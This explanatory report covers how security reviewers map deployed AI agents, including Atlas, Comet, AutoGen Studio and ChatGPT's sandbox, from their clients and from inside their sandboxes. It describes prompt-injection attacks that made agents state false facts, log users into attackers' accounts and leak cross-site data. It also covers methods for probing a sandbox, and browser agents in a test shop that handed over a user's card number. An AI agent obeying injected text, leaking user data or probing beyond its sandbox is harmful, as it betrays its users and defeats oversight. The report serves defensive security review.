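# Reviewing the security of deployed AI agents from the outside in and the inside out

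## The parts of a deployed agent and the kinds of security review

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read outside content and act through tools. A tool might fetch a web page, run a program or send an email. Companies sell agents as web browsers, desktop apps and coding assistants. An agent often has access to its user's files and logged-in accounts while it reads text that strangers wrote, so a successful attack can harm the user far more than a wrong answer would. Security reviewers look for places where an attacker could interfere and for restrictions that would stop the attack or limit the damage.

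Some reviewers work for the developer or with its help. Others have only the access any customer has. They can examine the program on their own machine and ask the agent to run code for them. How much these outsiders can learn depends on how the product divides its work between the user's machine and the developer's servers.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has a web page open and types "summarise this page and chart its figures".

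The request starts in the client, the part of the product that runs on the user's machine. The client combines the user's words with the text of the page and sends them on. The vendor writes the client, but the user owns the machine and can watch the client's processes, files and network traffic. The page's author also has some control at this step, because the page's text is sent with the request.

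The next part is the orchestration layer, the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and applies the product's rules. It can run on the user's machine, the vendor's servers or both. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a split arrangement in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's machine and has public source code. Before the user's message, Codex CLI inserts a description of the sandbox and of when to ask for permission, any standing instructions from the user's settings and files, and the current working folder. It sends all this with general instructions and a list of the available tools. OpenAI's server then arranges the material into a prompt, the full text that the model receives, and adds the system message, which ranks above everything else in the prompt. A user can therefore read nearly everything that Codex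 CLI contributes but cannot directly see what the server adds. Users see less of the model's input in products that assemble more of it on the vendor's servers.

The model usually runs on the vendor's servers, where only the vendor can inspect it. It produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Along with a tool call, Codex CLI may receive a readable summary of the model's reasoning. The reasoning itself arrives encrypted, and OpenAI's server can decrypt it. Someone who records the traffic can therefore read the tool calls, but at most a summary of the reasoning behind them.

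To draw the chart, the model writes a short Python program and requests the tool that runs Python. The request is only text, which the orchestration layer has to carry out. Before it does, ordinary software can block the call or ask the user to approve it. Protection may differ between tools in one product. For example, Codex CLI sandboxes only its own shell tool, which runs commands on the user's machine. Bolin explains that tools the user connects from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

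The Python program runs in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment for the agent's code. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, a technical brief from the security company Trend Micro, Park reconstructed this part of the path for ChatGPT's data-analysis feature. An OpenAI server passes the code to a small web application inside the sandbox, which passes it to a Jupyter kernel, a program that runs Python piece by piece and keeps the results in memory between pieces. Uploaded files and finished charts go into one folder by default. OpenAI controls this environment, but a user who can get the agent to run code can inspect whatever that code has permission to access. Park listed the running processes this way, but could not see the servers beyond the sandbox, so the part of the diagram that covers them is deduced.

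A sandbox can run on the user's machine instead of the vendor's servers. Park found that ChatGPT's Canvas feature ran Python in the user's browser through WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run compiled code, so the user could watch the code's network traffic directly. Canvas code could also reach the internet, unlike code in the server-side sandbox.

The orchestration layer then appends the program's output to the earlier input and queries the model again. The model may call another tool or write the summary, and the loop ends when it produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. A single request can involve hundreds of calls. Codex CLI resends the whole conversation each time it queries the model, partly so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it for customers who want no data retained. As a result, a close record of the exchange passes through the user's machine. An outsider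 can read less of the exchange if a product keeps the history on its servers.

### Terms for describing an attack

The web page in the example might contain a line, in print too small for a person to notice, that tells any AI system to report false figures. If the model follows that line, the page's author has carried out a prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats text in outside content as instructions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this form indirect because the attacker plants text where the agent will read it, without having to interact with the product. The attack is possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. NIST compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text that a visitor enters on a website runs as a database command.

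Prompt injection against a plain chatbot may only produce a misleading summary. An agent has tools, so the same attack can make it run an attacker's code or leak private data. NIST judged that existing defences did not stop every injection technique, and suggested that designers plan for injection wherever a model reads untrusted sources.

The attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can feed something into a system or get something out of it. NIST's glossary entry also includes points where an attacker can "cause an effect". In the example, the page's text is one such point, and an uploaded spreadsheet would be another. The reply is also one, because if the client automatically loads images that the reply links to, a link can carry private data to an outside server.

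A trust boundary is a place where data or control passes between parts that are trusted to different degrees. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the boundaries between processes, containers and virtual machines as examples, and advises that data crossing them may need to be checked or blocked. One boundary in the example lies between the sandbox and the server that receives its results. In June 2024 Park uploaded a crafted spreadsheet to ChatGPT and got only a generic error message. He attributes this to the sandbox returning an error in a form the server did not expect, and the server passing the problem on to the user's screen. By December the same file produced a properly handled error. The harm was slight, but the case shows why a server should check even the data its own sandbox sends.

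Marking a trust boundary on a diagram does not commit anyone to defending it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* quotes the security engineer Crispin Cowan, who writes that "security boundary" at Microsoft came to mean a trust boundary that the company had defended robustly for a long time. The post objects to the idea that a boundary exists only once a company commits to it. The distinction matters to reviewers because a vendor may respond to a report by saying it never intended to defend that boundary.

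A threat model sets out which attackers a system should withstand and what they might do. Microsoft recommends listing, for each threat, the attacker, the conditions the attack needs, the attacker's actions and the consequences. In the example, the attacker could be someone who writes a web page, and the attack needs a reader who has also uploaded a private document. The attacker hides text in the page that makes the agent alter the document, and the reader then passes on a falsified file. Park's threat model similarly assumes that attackers want the user's conversations and documents, because the sandbox's own code and data are not normally sensitive.

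### How a sandbox separates code from its host

The host is the computer on which a sandbox runs. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, files and devices. Programs access these through system calls to a kernel. The common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls.

A container shares its host's kernel. NIST's draft guide to container security describes containers as giving each application its own view of one shared operating system, so that it "can only see and affect itself". The host's kernel enforces that separation and can also refuse some system calls, but a bug in the calls it permits may let code escape the container. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox that Google created, promote it as an alternative and describe code in a container as "only one system call away from host compromise". Microsoft does not regard a container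 as a robust security boundary if its design lets an administrator's process inside it interact with the host.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, which the project calls the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux in the language Go. When code in the sandbox asks for its process number, the Sentry answers from its own table and the host's kernel plays no part. Other requests do lead the Sentry to make system calls of its own, from a short permitted list, but it never passes the original call through. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. The arrangement also affects what a reviewer can learn from inside. Code that asks for the kernel's log gets messages that gVisor makes up, so the log reveals nothing about the host.

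A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. A program called a hypervisor manages the machine and handles the limited set of events that pass out of it. Microsoft's *Containers vs. virtual machines* recommends this design when a strong security boundary is critical. gVisor's developers call it the gold standard of isolation, but it uses a lot of memory and processing power. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that virtualization hardware does not necessarily make a system safer by itself, because the software that simulates devices can be more complicated than a simple system call, and a bug in it carries the same kind of risk. Vendors can also combine the designs, for example by running containers or gVisor inside a virtual machine.

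| Kind of sandbox | Kernel that answers the code's system calls | What separates the code from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's own | Restrictions that the host's kernel enforces |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor's Sentry | The Sentry, then restrictions on the Sentry itself |
| Virtual machine | A separate, complete kernel | The hypervisor and simulated hardware |

None of these designs protects what the vendor puts inside the sandbox. An attacker who controls the code there can use every file and connection that the code can use, which in the running example includes the user's uploaded documents, even if the host is safe. According to gVisor's documentation, a sandbox is "not a substitute for a secure architecture". gVisor also leaves some attacks to other defences, including side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from the physical behaviour of a shared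 processor.

### Access and direction

Security testers classify reviews by how much the reviewer knows about the system's internals. A black-box reviewer has no such knowledge and works from what the product does. A grey-box reviewer has some, which matches NIST's definition of *gray box testing*. For an agent, that knowledge might come from design documents or from traces that record the model's inputs and tool calls. A white-box reviewer has full access to code and configuration, though NIST's *White Box Testing* entry requires slightly less, "explicit and substantial knowledge" of the internals.

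Reviews also differ in where they begin. An outside-in review starts at the client and maps the system through processes, logs, developer tools and network traffic. An inside-out review runs code in the agent's sandbox and records what is visible and reachable from there. *The Agentic AI Attack Surface* (Abutbul, 2026) uses these two names for a review of OpenAI's Atlas browser that used both approaches.

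Whether a review is inside-out and whether it is white-box are separate choices, although both terms suggest an insider. A customer who runs code in a sandbox has a position inside the system but may know nothing about its design, while an engineer with the full source code can still begin at the client. Conventional security testing makes the same distinction. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) discusses whether testers work from outside or inside a network separately from what they know beforehand. Its internal testers may start with anything from an ordinary user's access to an administrator's.

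| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside-in | A customer records the client's network traffic | A tester compares that traffic with traces from the vendor's servers | An engineer follows the request through the source code |
| Inside-out | A customer runs code to find out which files it can open | A tester checks the results against a design document | An engineer checks them against the sandbox's actual settings |

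Access can also vary within one product. The source code of Codex CLI is public, so anyone can do a white-box review of that client without OpenAI's help, but OpenAI's server and model are closed.

When the same people test from both outside and inside, NIST advises them to do the external testing first. Otherwise they bring inside information to a test meant to show what an outsider could do. This advice applies to agents if the aim is to imitate an attacker. A reviewer who mainly wants an accurate picture of the system has less reason to follow it, because a name found in the sandbox may explain an entry in the client's logs.

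### Permission and disclosure

Either kind of review may probe a live service that belongs to someone else, and it can look like an attack to the service's operators, so reviewers need permission before they start. NIST requires senior management to know about and approve even covert tests, which an organisation's technical staff do not know about.

Outside researchers often get permission to test a system through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws. OpenAI runs one through the platform Bugcrowd. Researchers may test only the systems listed in the rules, and only with their own accounts unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report the flaw at once and delete their copies. OpenAI offers safe harbor, meaning protection for researchers who follow the rules. Running code inside ChatGPT's Python sandbox does not count as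 a flaw, because the sandbox is meant to run code.

Prompt injection is hard to handle in a bounty programme because an attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a separate bounty for safety problems, which covers outside text that hijacks a user's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive information. To qualify, the hijacking must work at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easier to confirm, but excludes an attack that succeeds once in ten attempts, which could still do serious harm if placed on a busy website. The bounty does not cover jailbreaks, in which users themselves get a model to ignore its restrictions.

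Scope is harder to define for agents because they connect to other companies' services. OpenAI's permission covers OpenAI's systems, and the rules of its safety bounty require researchers who test outside tool connections to obey any third party's terms. A tester can avoid most of this difficulty by owning every part of the experiment, including the hostile web page, the account that visits it and the "private" documents at risk.

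Researchers normally report a flaw privately before they publish it, so the vendor can fix it before attackers learn how it works. OpenAI's bounty rules require researchers to keep details confidential until the company authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days of the report. When OpenAI's own staff find flaws in other companies' software, it also prefers to report them privately, and by default avoids public bug trackers.

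## Mapping an agent from its client

An outside-in reviewer can list the client's processes, read its logs, open its developer tools, unpack its files, look for services it runs locally and record its traffic. These methods let the reviewer observe the client directly, but the reviewer has to infer what the vendor's servers do from the traffic to and from them.

Abutbul used several of these methods in May 2026 to review Atlas, OpenAI's browser with ChatGPT built in. His review appeared on the website of Prompt Security, a SentinelOne company that sells AI security tools and so benefits if readers conclude that agents need more protection. Readers can check part of his map against OpenAI engineers' earlier description of how they built the browser.

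### Processes and logs

A process list gives the name of each running program and shows which program started it. Logs add the time of each event and sometimes a message. If two processes write log entries moments apart whenever the user sends a prompt, they are probably working on the same task. But developers choose the names and decide what to log, so a reviewer can easily infer too much from process names or logs.

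Abutbul searched the Mac's system log for two process names, "ChatGPT Atlas" and "Aura". He describes Aura as an internal orchestration layer that manages the AI's state. The review includes his search filter but none of the log entries. Because the filter matches entries from either process, it could have returned results even if no process called Aura was running.

OpenAI's description of the browser, *How we built OWL, the new architecture behind our ChatGPT‑based browser, Atlas* (Rockot and Goodger, 2025), does not mention Aura. It describes two main parts. The Atlas app, called the OWL Client, provides the interface. Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, runs as a separate process called the OWL Host, so the app survives if Chromium crashes. Shortly before the launch, BGR's *Will OpenAI Launch Its ChatGPT Browser At DevDay 2025?* (2025) reported "Aura" as a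 rumoured name for the whole browser. A process called Aura may have kept an old product name. It could still have done orchestration work, but the published evidence does not establish that.

Even if the log had shown Aura blocking an action, Aura might have made the decision itself or carried out an instruction from a server. The server might also apply other rules that leave no trace on the user's machine. A component's name and log entries on the client show that it exists, but not what the server enforces.

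Examining the program's code gives firmer results. wts.dev's *How I "hacked" ChatGPT Atlas... and why it wasn't patched* describes how an independent researcher reverse-engineered Atlas, working out its design from the shipped program. The researcher found the same two apps that OpenAI describes and a flaw in the link between them. macOS asks users before an app can use protected resources such as the microphone, and it usually extends that permission to processes the app starts. Atlas could be made to start a different program in place of its own copy of Chromium, so a malicious program already on the Mac could use the microphone with the permission the user had given Atlas.

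OpenAI decided not to patch the flaw. According to wts.dev, the decision stems from Chrome's threat model, which excludes attackers who can already run software on the machine. Both parts and the link between them were on the user's Mac, so the researcher could show that the flaw existed without knowing anything about OpenAI's servers.

### Developer tools and the page envelope

A browser's developer tools display a page's code, stored data and network requests. They show requests before encryption and replies after decryption, so a reviewer can read both. The code can also reveal unannounced features. In August 2025, Tibor Blaho found a hidden "use cloud browser" option in ChatGPT's web app, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI readies ChatGPT to power its upcoming AI browser*. The option worked only in a browser that identified itself as ChatGPT and Chrome on a Mac. TestingCatalog correctly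 inferred from this that OpenAI's unreleased browser would use Chromium. The condition was good evidence because it had to match the real browser for the option to work there.

Abutbul launched Atlas with a setting that opens the developer tools in every tab. OpenAI had moved the app's interface out of Chromium, so tools attached to a tab could miss requests that the app sent by itself.

According to Abutbul, Atlas does not give the model a raw web page. It extracts and sanitises the text, then puts it in an envelope with labelled fields for the page's address, title and content. The labels mark which text came from the page. If a page's author could end the content field early, the text after it would appear outside the envelope, and the model might treat it as an instruction from the user or OpenAI. This is why Abutbul calls the envelope a critical trust boundary. But an injection can also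 work without escaping the envelope, because the model may follow instructions inside the content field.

The review shows the envelope as a template containing an example article rather than as a captured request, and it does not explain what the sanitising removes. To find out, a reviewer could publish a page with one unusual word in its visible text and another in its hidden text, then check which words the client sends. The result would be incomplete if OpenAI's servers filtered the text again before passing it to the model.

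The model that operates the browser also takes an image of the screen as input, according to Rockot and Goodger. Chromium draws drop-down menus in separate windows, so Atlas adds them to the image in agent mode. Words in a picture could therefore reach the model without passing through the text envelope.

### The four boundaries in Atlas

Abutbul places the envelope second in a list of four security boundaries.

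| Boundary | What crosses it | Evidence in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Content ingestion | Web pages, scripts and media enter the browser | Atlas uses Chromium, as OpenAI confirms |
| Context translation | Page text becomes part of the model's input | A template of the envelope |
| Tool execution | Code from the model runs in a sandbox | Results of running Python in the sandbox |
| Behavioural constraints | The agent's intended actions meet the product's rules | Two kinds of rule, with no code or test |

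The two kinds of rule are blocks on local addresses and restrictions on captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Abutbul says that software outside the model enforces them. That may be correct, but the review does not show whether the software runs on the Mac or on OpenAI's servers, or what happens when the model tries to break a rule.

OpenAI engineers Rockot and Goodger say the agent's clicks and keystrokes go straight to the part of Chromium that displays the page, never through the more privileged browser layer. They say this keeps the agent from triggering keyboard shortcuts that affect the browser itself. They also describe a logged-out mode in which each agent session gets its own temporary storage, which Atlas discards when the session ends. These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own design, but an outsider could have tested both on a Mac.

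Abutbul writes that the same four boundaries appear in any system with this architecture. They are a reasonable checklist, but a review of one product cannot show how widely they apply. Nobody can repeat his work now, because OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent features into ChatGPT's desktop app and Chrome extension, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. Prompt Security last updated the review a week after that date, but it still describes Atlas in the present tense.

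Atlas also changed often while it was available. The release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* list new builds on 24 February, 3 March and 10 March 2026. Abutbul does not say which build he examined.

### Files shipped with the client

A client's installed files contain its code and settings, and sometimes browser extensions. A reviewer can search them for the commands the client accepts and the checks it applies. Developers can make the code hard to read and may ship functions that never run. If a server makes a decision, the files may contain only the request for that decision.

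Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet* maps Comet, an agentic browser from the AI search company Perplexity, using its extensions, developer tools and traffic. Researchers at Zenity, a security vendor, found three built-in extensions. One carries out the agent's actions, another manages tabs and gives the assistant access to browsing history and page content, and the third only holds files for the interface. All three update from Perplexity's servers.

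The client and server communicate through two channels. The first carries the conversation. When the model needs to operate the browser, a message on that channel prompts the client to open the second, which carries the server's commands to click, fill in forms or read pages. To describe a page, the client sends an outline that gives each link, button and text box a reference, which the model can use to specify what to click. Zenity Labs could read the commands and the client's answers, but the model that chose the commands ran on Perplexity's servers.

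Comet enforced some of its limits on the client. Before the agent opened an address, code in one extension checked whether it pointed to a file on the user's disk, a site that Perplexity or the user had blocked, or an internal browser page such as the settings or the password manager. When Zenity Labs added a site to the user's block list, Comet did not open it. This code is much better evidence of an enforced limit than a process name, because the reviewer can read the rule and see where the software applies it. But it covers only the actions that go through that check. Perplexity's servers may have applied other limits, so the absence of a rule from the client's code does not mean that Comet lacked it.

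SquareX, which sells browser security software, reported a more powerful function in the same product on 19 November 2025. The function used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. SiliconANGLE's *SquareX warns hidden API in Perplexity’s Comet browser enables full device takeover* (2025) explains that the function let Comet's built-in extensions run commands on the user's computer, which traditional browsers prohibit. SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* says that users could not disable these extensions. In SquareX's demonstration, a malicious copy of Comet's analytics extension used the function to run the WannaCry ransomware.

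Perplexity called the report "entirely false". It said the attack required developer mode, the user's consent and manual installation of an extension, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. According to SecurityWeek, Perplexity also said that users must agree to install a local MCP tool and confirm its commands. Perplexity said it could not open SquareX's bug report. SquareX acknowledged that its demonstration needed user interaction, but said it was meant to show how much the function could do. An attacker might reach the function in other ways, such as by compromising a supplier.

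The demonstration is good evidence that the capability existed. It is weaker evidence of how much danger an ordinary user faced, which depends on how an attacker could reach the function and whether Comet really asked for confirmation each time.

Perplexity then changed the product. Hackread's *Hidden 'AI Key' in Perplexity's Comet Browser Allows Full Device Control* reports that the attack worked one day and failed the next, with an error message that local MCP was not enabled. SquareX's head of research, Nishant Sharma, told Help Net Security that Perplexity had not publicly documented the change, and hoped the company would not silently turn the function back on. The error message suggests, but does not prove, that Perplexity disabled the function without removing it.

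### Services on the user's machine

Some clients run a small server on the user's machine so that programs can communicate. A reviewer can list the ports that accept connections, identify the program behind each one and check whether it requires a password. Many of these services accept connections only from the same machine (localhost). An agent that browses the web from that machine can weaken this protection, which developers often consider sufficient.

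In June 2026 Microsoft described an attack of this kind, which it named AutoJack. The target was AutoGen Studio, a tool from Microsoft for prototyping systems of several agents. A development version included a local control service that started MCP tool servers. The service had three weaknesses:

- It trusted connections that appeared to come from localhost.
- The main login check skipped it, even when the developer had turned on authentication.
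- It ran any program that a request named, whether or not the program was a tool server.

If an agent on the same machine opened a hostile web page, the page could contact the service and run a program with the developer's permissions. In Microsoft's demonstration, a calculator app opened within seconds of the agent loading the page.

Microsoft's explanation of the first weakness is incomplete. A browser labels this type of connection with the site of the page that opened it, so the service would reject a hostile page in a person's ordinary browser. Microsoft says a page in an agent's browser passes the check because the browser is on the same machine. But a person's browser is usually on the same machine too, and the post does not explain why the label would differ.

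The control service never reached a packaged release. Microsoft downloaded the current package from PyPI, the public index of Python software, and searched all 55 of its Python files without finding the service. The flaw affected only people who had built AutoGen Studio from its source code before the fix. The search is conclusive for that package because a service that runs on the user's machine needs code there. The same kind of search would reveal very little about a service that runs on a vendor's server.

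### Traffic between client and server

Even encrypted traffic shows which servers a client contacts, when, and roughly how much it sends, but not what the client is doing. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which proposes a defence for coding agents, compares an agent installing a software package with one leaking data to an attacker. To the operating system, both look like a connection to some address on the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

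A reviewer can read the client's requests with an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between the client and the internet. Once the reviewer has made the browser trust the proxy's certificate, the proxy decrypts each request, records it and encrypts it again for the server. This may fail if the client accepts only the vendor's own certificate.

In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) used a proxy to audit ten popular Chrome extensions that add an AI assistant to the browser. They tested each extension on 20 websites, ten public and ten with private information. On each site, they asked the assistant to summarise the page and then answer a question about it.

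Nine extensions sent the user's query to their developers' own servers, which passed it to a model. The tenth, ChatGPT for Google, sent it directly to ChatGPT through the user's account. The Merlin extension sent the contents of web forms, including a Social Security number typed into a US tax website. It also sent users' queries to Google Analytics. The Harpa extension collected the full page on all 20 sites, although according to its store listing it did not collect user data. These findings are hard to dispute, because the proxy recorded both the data leaving the machine and the server it went to.

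Reviewers can also use a client's traffic to infer what the server does. When the user asked for a summary, Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address, and the reply gave the location of an uploaded file. Vekaria and colleagues inferred that Perplexity's server had fetched the page. A server without the user's login could not fetch a private page this way, so the design protects private information. The traffic also contained system prompts from some of the extensions.

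The audit's findings about user profiles are less direct. The researchers revealed facts about an invented user, such as a home in Beverly Hills and a private jet, and then asked the assistants questions such as whether the user was rich. They repeated the questions in a new tab to see whether the information carried over. When they revealed the facts through searches, four assistants learned all five attributes and used them in the new tab.

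Vekaria and colleagues suggest that two of the four, Monica and Sider, probably kept profiles on their servers. The traffic supports this, because neither sent the chat history with its queries. A third, Copilot, stored the full history in the browser and sent it with each query, so it did not need a server profile to remember the user. In control tests, Monica and Sider gave the "right" answers about the user's age and interests even though the researchers had revealed nothing, so those answers are not evidence of a profile. The researchers also could not tell whether deleting an account's history on the client deleted the server's copy.

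### Test websites

Reviewers can also observe an agent from a website they control. *FP-Agent* (2026) used this method to study whether websites can distinguish seven browsing agents by their browser characteristics and behaviour. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) combined test websites with public documentation and source code, but did not intercept traffic between the agents and their vendors.

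The researchers took 15 measurements of eight browser agents and counted 30 vulnerabilities, with at least two in each agent. They excluded problems that the agent's underlying browser also had. The total includes seven cases in which an agent can use only a model on someone else's servers, which is a privacy risk but not a flaw in the usual sense. Six agents gave no warning about a test page on Google's list of dangerous sites. Browserbase's agent Director used a version of Chromium 16 major releases out of date, though Browserbase later updated it.

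To test the agents' decisions, Ukani and colleagues built a fictional shoe shop and asked each agent to find the lowest price. Some pages offered a discount in exchange for personal details, while others hid the price until the agent supplied them. Director gave away an invented user's credit card number. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use said it intended to do the same, but an alert stopped it.

A test website can show that an agent disclosed something, but often not why. One page asked agents to create a passkey, which replaces a password, and recorded that Director did. Browserbase's documentation included code for bypassing such requests, and Ukani and colleagues suspected that Director used it but could not confirm this. They left for future research what happens to data after it leaves the user's device.

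### Tracing data between websites

A list of components does not show what an attacker could do with them. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, examines whose data moves where in agentic browsers and divides these products into four trust zones. The first is the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's local state. The second is the third-party servers that run the model. The third is the websites that the user visits, each separate from the others and with its own private data. The fourth is the external network, which contains everything else, including attackers' sites.

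The company then identified four kinds of data flow that can break the separation between zones.

| Flow | Where the data goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | From the external network into the chat | The agent reads a hostile page |
| Context in | From a user's website into the chat | The agent reads the user's messages |
| Reverse context in | From the chat into a user's website or browsing history | The agent logs the user in to an account |
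| Context out | From the chat to the external network | The agent opens a link that contains private text |

Each flow may be part of a useful feature, but an attacker can do more harm by combining them. With injection alone, Trail of Bits made an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. By adding reverse context in, the researchers silently logged a user in to an attacker's account, where the user might enter private information. Injection, context in and context out together let a hostile page steal data from another site, because the agent's requests automatically included the user's login cookies. Restricting the agent to approved domains did not reliably prevent leaks, because the researchers could hide data in the web addresses the agent looked up.

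Trail of Bits does not name the products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so readers cannot check the results or tell whether the flaws remain. The attacks still provide evidence that a map of the client cannot, because if private data reaches the tester's server, nothing in the product stopped it, including any checks on the vendor's servers that the tester could not see.

Browsers have a same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading data on another. Trail of Bits proposes extending it to agents. An agent could make requests freely until it read a page or file. After that, it could contact only the site the content came from, and if the chat contained content from several sources, it could make no requests at all. This would prevent one site from stealing another's data, but it would also stop an agent from comparing prices at two shops in the same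 chat. As a simpler short-term measure, the company recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. Users would then have to log in again whenever a task needed one of their accounts.

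## Mapping an agent from inside its sandbox

An inside-out reviewer asks the agent to run small programs in its sandbox and reads the output. The programs list files, print settings and try to open connections. When the sandbox runs on the vendor's servers, this lets an outsider directly examine an environment they could only infer from the client's traffic.

### What code in the sandbox can record

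| What the code records | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Paths it can read | What an attacker who controlled the code could steal |
| Paths it can write | What the attacker could alter or leave for other programs |
| Kernel name and version | Which kind of sandbox separates the code from the host |
| Installed software | Which tools the attacker would have |
| Environment variables | Settings, credentials and the names of other services |
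| Network addresses that respond | Routes by which data could leave |
| Data from earlier sessions | Whether the sandbox separates conversations and users |

The surest way to test access to a path is to try to open or write a file there, because a sandbox can impose stricter rules that Linux's file permissions do not show.

Kernel information is easier to misread, because a container's host kernel and a virtual machine's own kernel can both look like ordinary Linux. According to Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, the cloud version of ChatGPT Work, an agent OpenAI launched in July 2026, runs in a microVM (a stripped-down virtual machine). A reviewer inside it who saw only a Linux version number could mistake it for a container. gVisor adds another source of confusion, because its Sentry component handles requests for kernel information instead of the host.

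An agent may still be able to do a task when its sandbox lacks the usual program for it. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, an early map of ChatGPT's container, describes a search for the container's network address. The two usual commands were not installed, so the writer asked ChatGPT, which found the address with a few lines of Python.

The same exploration shows that failed connections are hard to interpret. The container could not look up website names or reach public addresses, which suggested that it had no network. Yet it was running a web server, which puzzled the writer. The web server is probably how the sandbox receives code and returns results, which it must do even without internet access. In Park's reconstruction of ChatGPT's data-analysis feature, OpenAI's server sends code to a small web application inside the sandbox.

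Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts. Developers use them for settings and sometimes for passwords or access tokens, which any code in the sandbox can then read. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) calls this arguably the simplest way to give an agent access to a service, and the least secure. Cloudflare sells an alternative where a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential to each request, so the agent's code never holds it. A reviewer who finds a credential should record it without trying it on other servers, because the vendor's permission may not cover them.

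To look for data from earlier sessions, a reviewer can leave a harmless marker file in one conversation and search for it in the next, then repeat the search from a second account. Leftover data can reveal a lot about a sandbox's owner. The UK AI Security Institute's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that an agent in a sandbox at the institute worked out a timeline of the institute's past research activities.

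### Automated probes

ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* automates much of this work. ControlPlane, a security consultancy that sells reviews of AI systems, designed the program to run inside any sandbox and report which of the machine's resources it can reach from there. In an ordinary container, the reviewer runs the probe directly. To test a coding agent, the reviewer asks the agent to run it, so the probe is subject to the same limits as the agent's other commands.

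The program runs a series of tasks, and the reviewer can choose which groups to include. One task searches for Unix sockets, special files through which programs on the same machine communicate, because a socket may connect the sandbox to a more powerful program outside it. Crawling the file system can take a long time, so a fast mode skips large folders unlikely to contain anything interesting. ControlPlane warns that this mode can miss sockets in those folders.

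The probe prints its report on the screen and tries to save it to a file, so the reviewer still gets the results if the sandbox forbids writing. Having two copies does not protect against an agent that alters the output in transit. Comparing them would catch a careless alteration, but an agent that controlled both could change both. For a coding agent on the user's machine, a reviewer could also check the client's record of the command's output.

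An automated probe makes it easier to compare versions of a product, because two reviewers who ask an agent different questions may produce different maps of the same sandbox. ControlPlane runs its probe repeatedly on agent products and publishes reports of what has changed.

A developer can also build such tests into the product. *Canary Probe Verification*, from the documentation of the small agent project OpenParallax, describes one example. After the software applies its sandbox, the agent attempts several operations that the sandbox should block, and the software reports whether the restrictions work. This can catch a sandbox that has failed silently because of a kernel bug or a wrong setting. Unlike an outsider running sandbox-probe, the developer knows which operations should fail and doesn't have to judge whether each result was intended. The method still tests only the operations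 on its list, so it could miss a route that the developer never thought to block.

### The sandbox in Atlas

In the inside-out half of the Atlas review, Abutbul first found that Atlas ran Python in a Jupyter environment on OpenAI's servers. He then wrote a short program to list the files it could reach, starting from the sandbox's home folder. In a hidden folder, he found a library of tools that has "caas" in its name and does not appear on PyPI. Abutbul reports that the library moves data between the sandbox and the user interface.

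Abutbul calls the library a trust boundary because it connects two parts of the system. He argues that nobody outside OpenAI can audit it, but that claim is too broad. Code that can load a Python library can normally read its files, so he could probably have examined the half that runs in the sandbox, though an outsider cannot inspect the programs on OpenAI's servers that receive the library's data. The review gives the library's location but none of its code.

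Abutbul then sorted operations into two lists.

| Permitted | Blocked |
|---|---|
| Reading the Python version | Opening four system folders, including those for settings and process information |
| Measuring the machine's performance | Making web requests |
| Listing installed packages | Running shell commands |
| Using a workspace that lasts for the session | Gaining higher privileges, and loading outside content through XML files |

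The review does not show the output or error message for each operation, so readers cannot tell whether the operating system or other software blocked a command, or whether the model declined to run it.

Two of the entries also show less than Abutbul concludes. Abutbul attributes the protection against harmful XML to hardened libraries and names one installed package, defusedxml. That package protects a program that uses it to read a hostile document, but an attacker who already controls the code can use a different XML library. Abutbul takes the failed web request as evidence that the container enforces a strict "air-gap", meaning complete separation from any network. The failed request shows only that one kind of connection did not work, and the sandbox might still have been able to reach an internal server.

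Abutbul writes that the lists do not show whether the boundaries hold under attack, only "that they exist." He ran ordinary operations and recorded which ones failed. To test a boundary's strength, he would have had to try many ways around it.

### ChatGPT's container in January 2026

On 26 January 2026, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, published a more detailed exploration of an OpenAI sandbox, *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026). It described several new features that he could not find documented. He repeated some of his experiments in a free account and found the same features there, so they were not limited to a preview for selected users.

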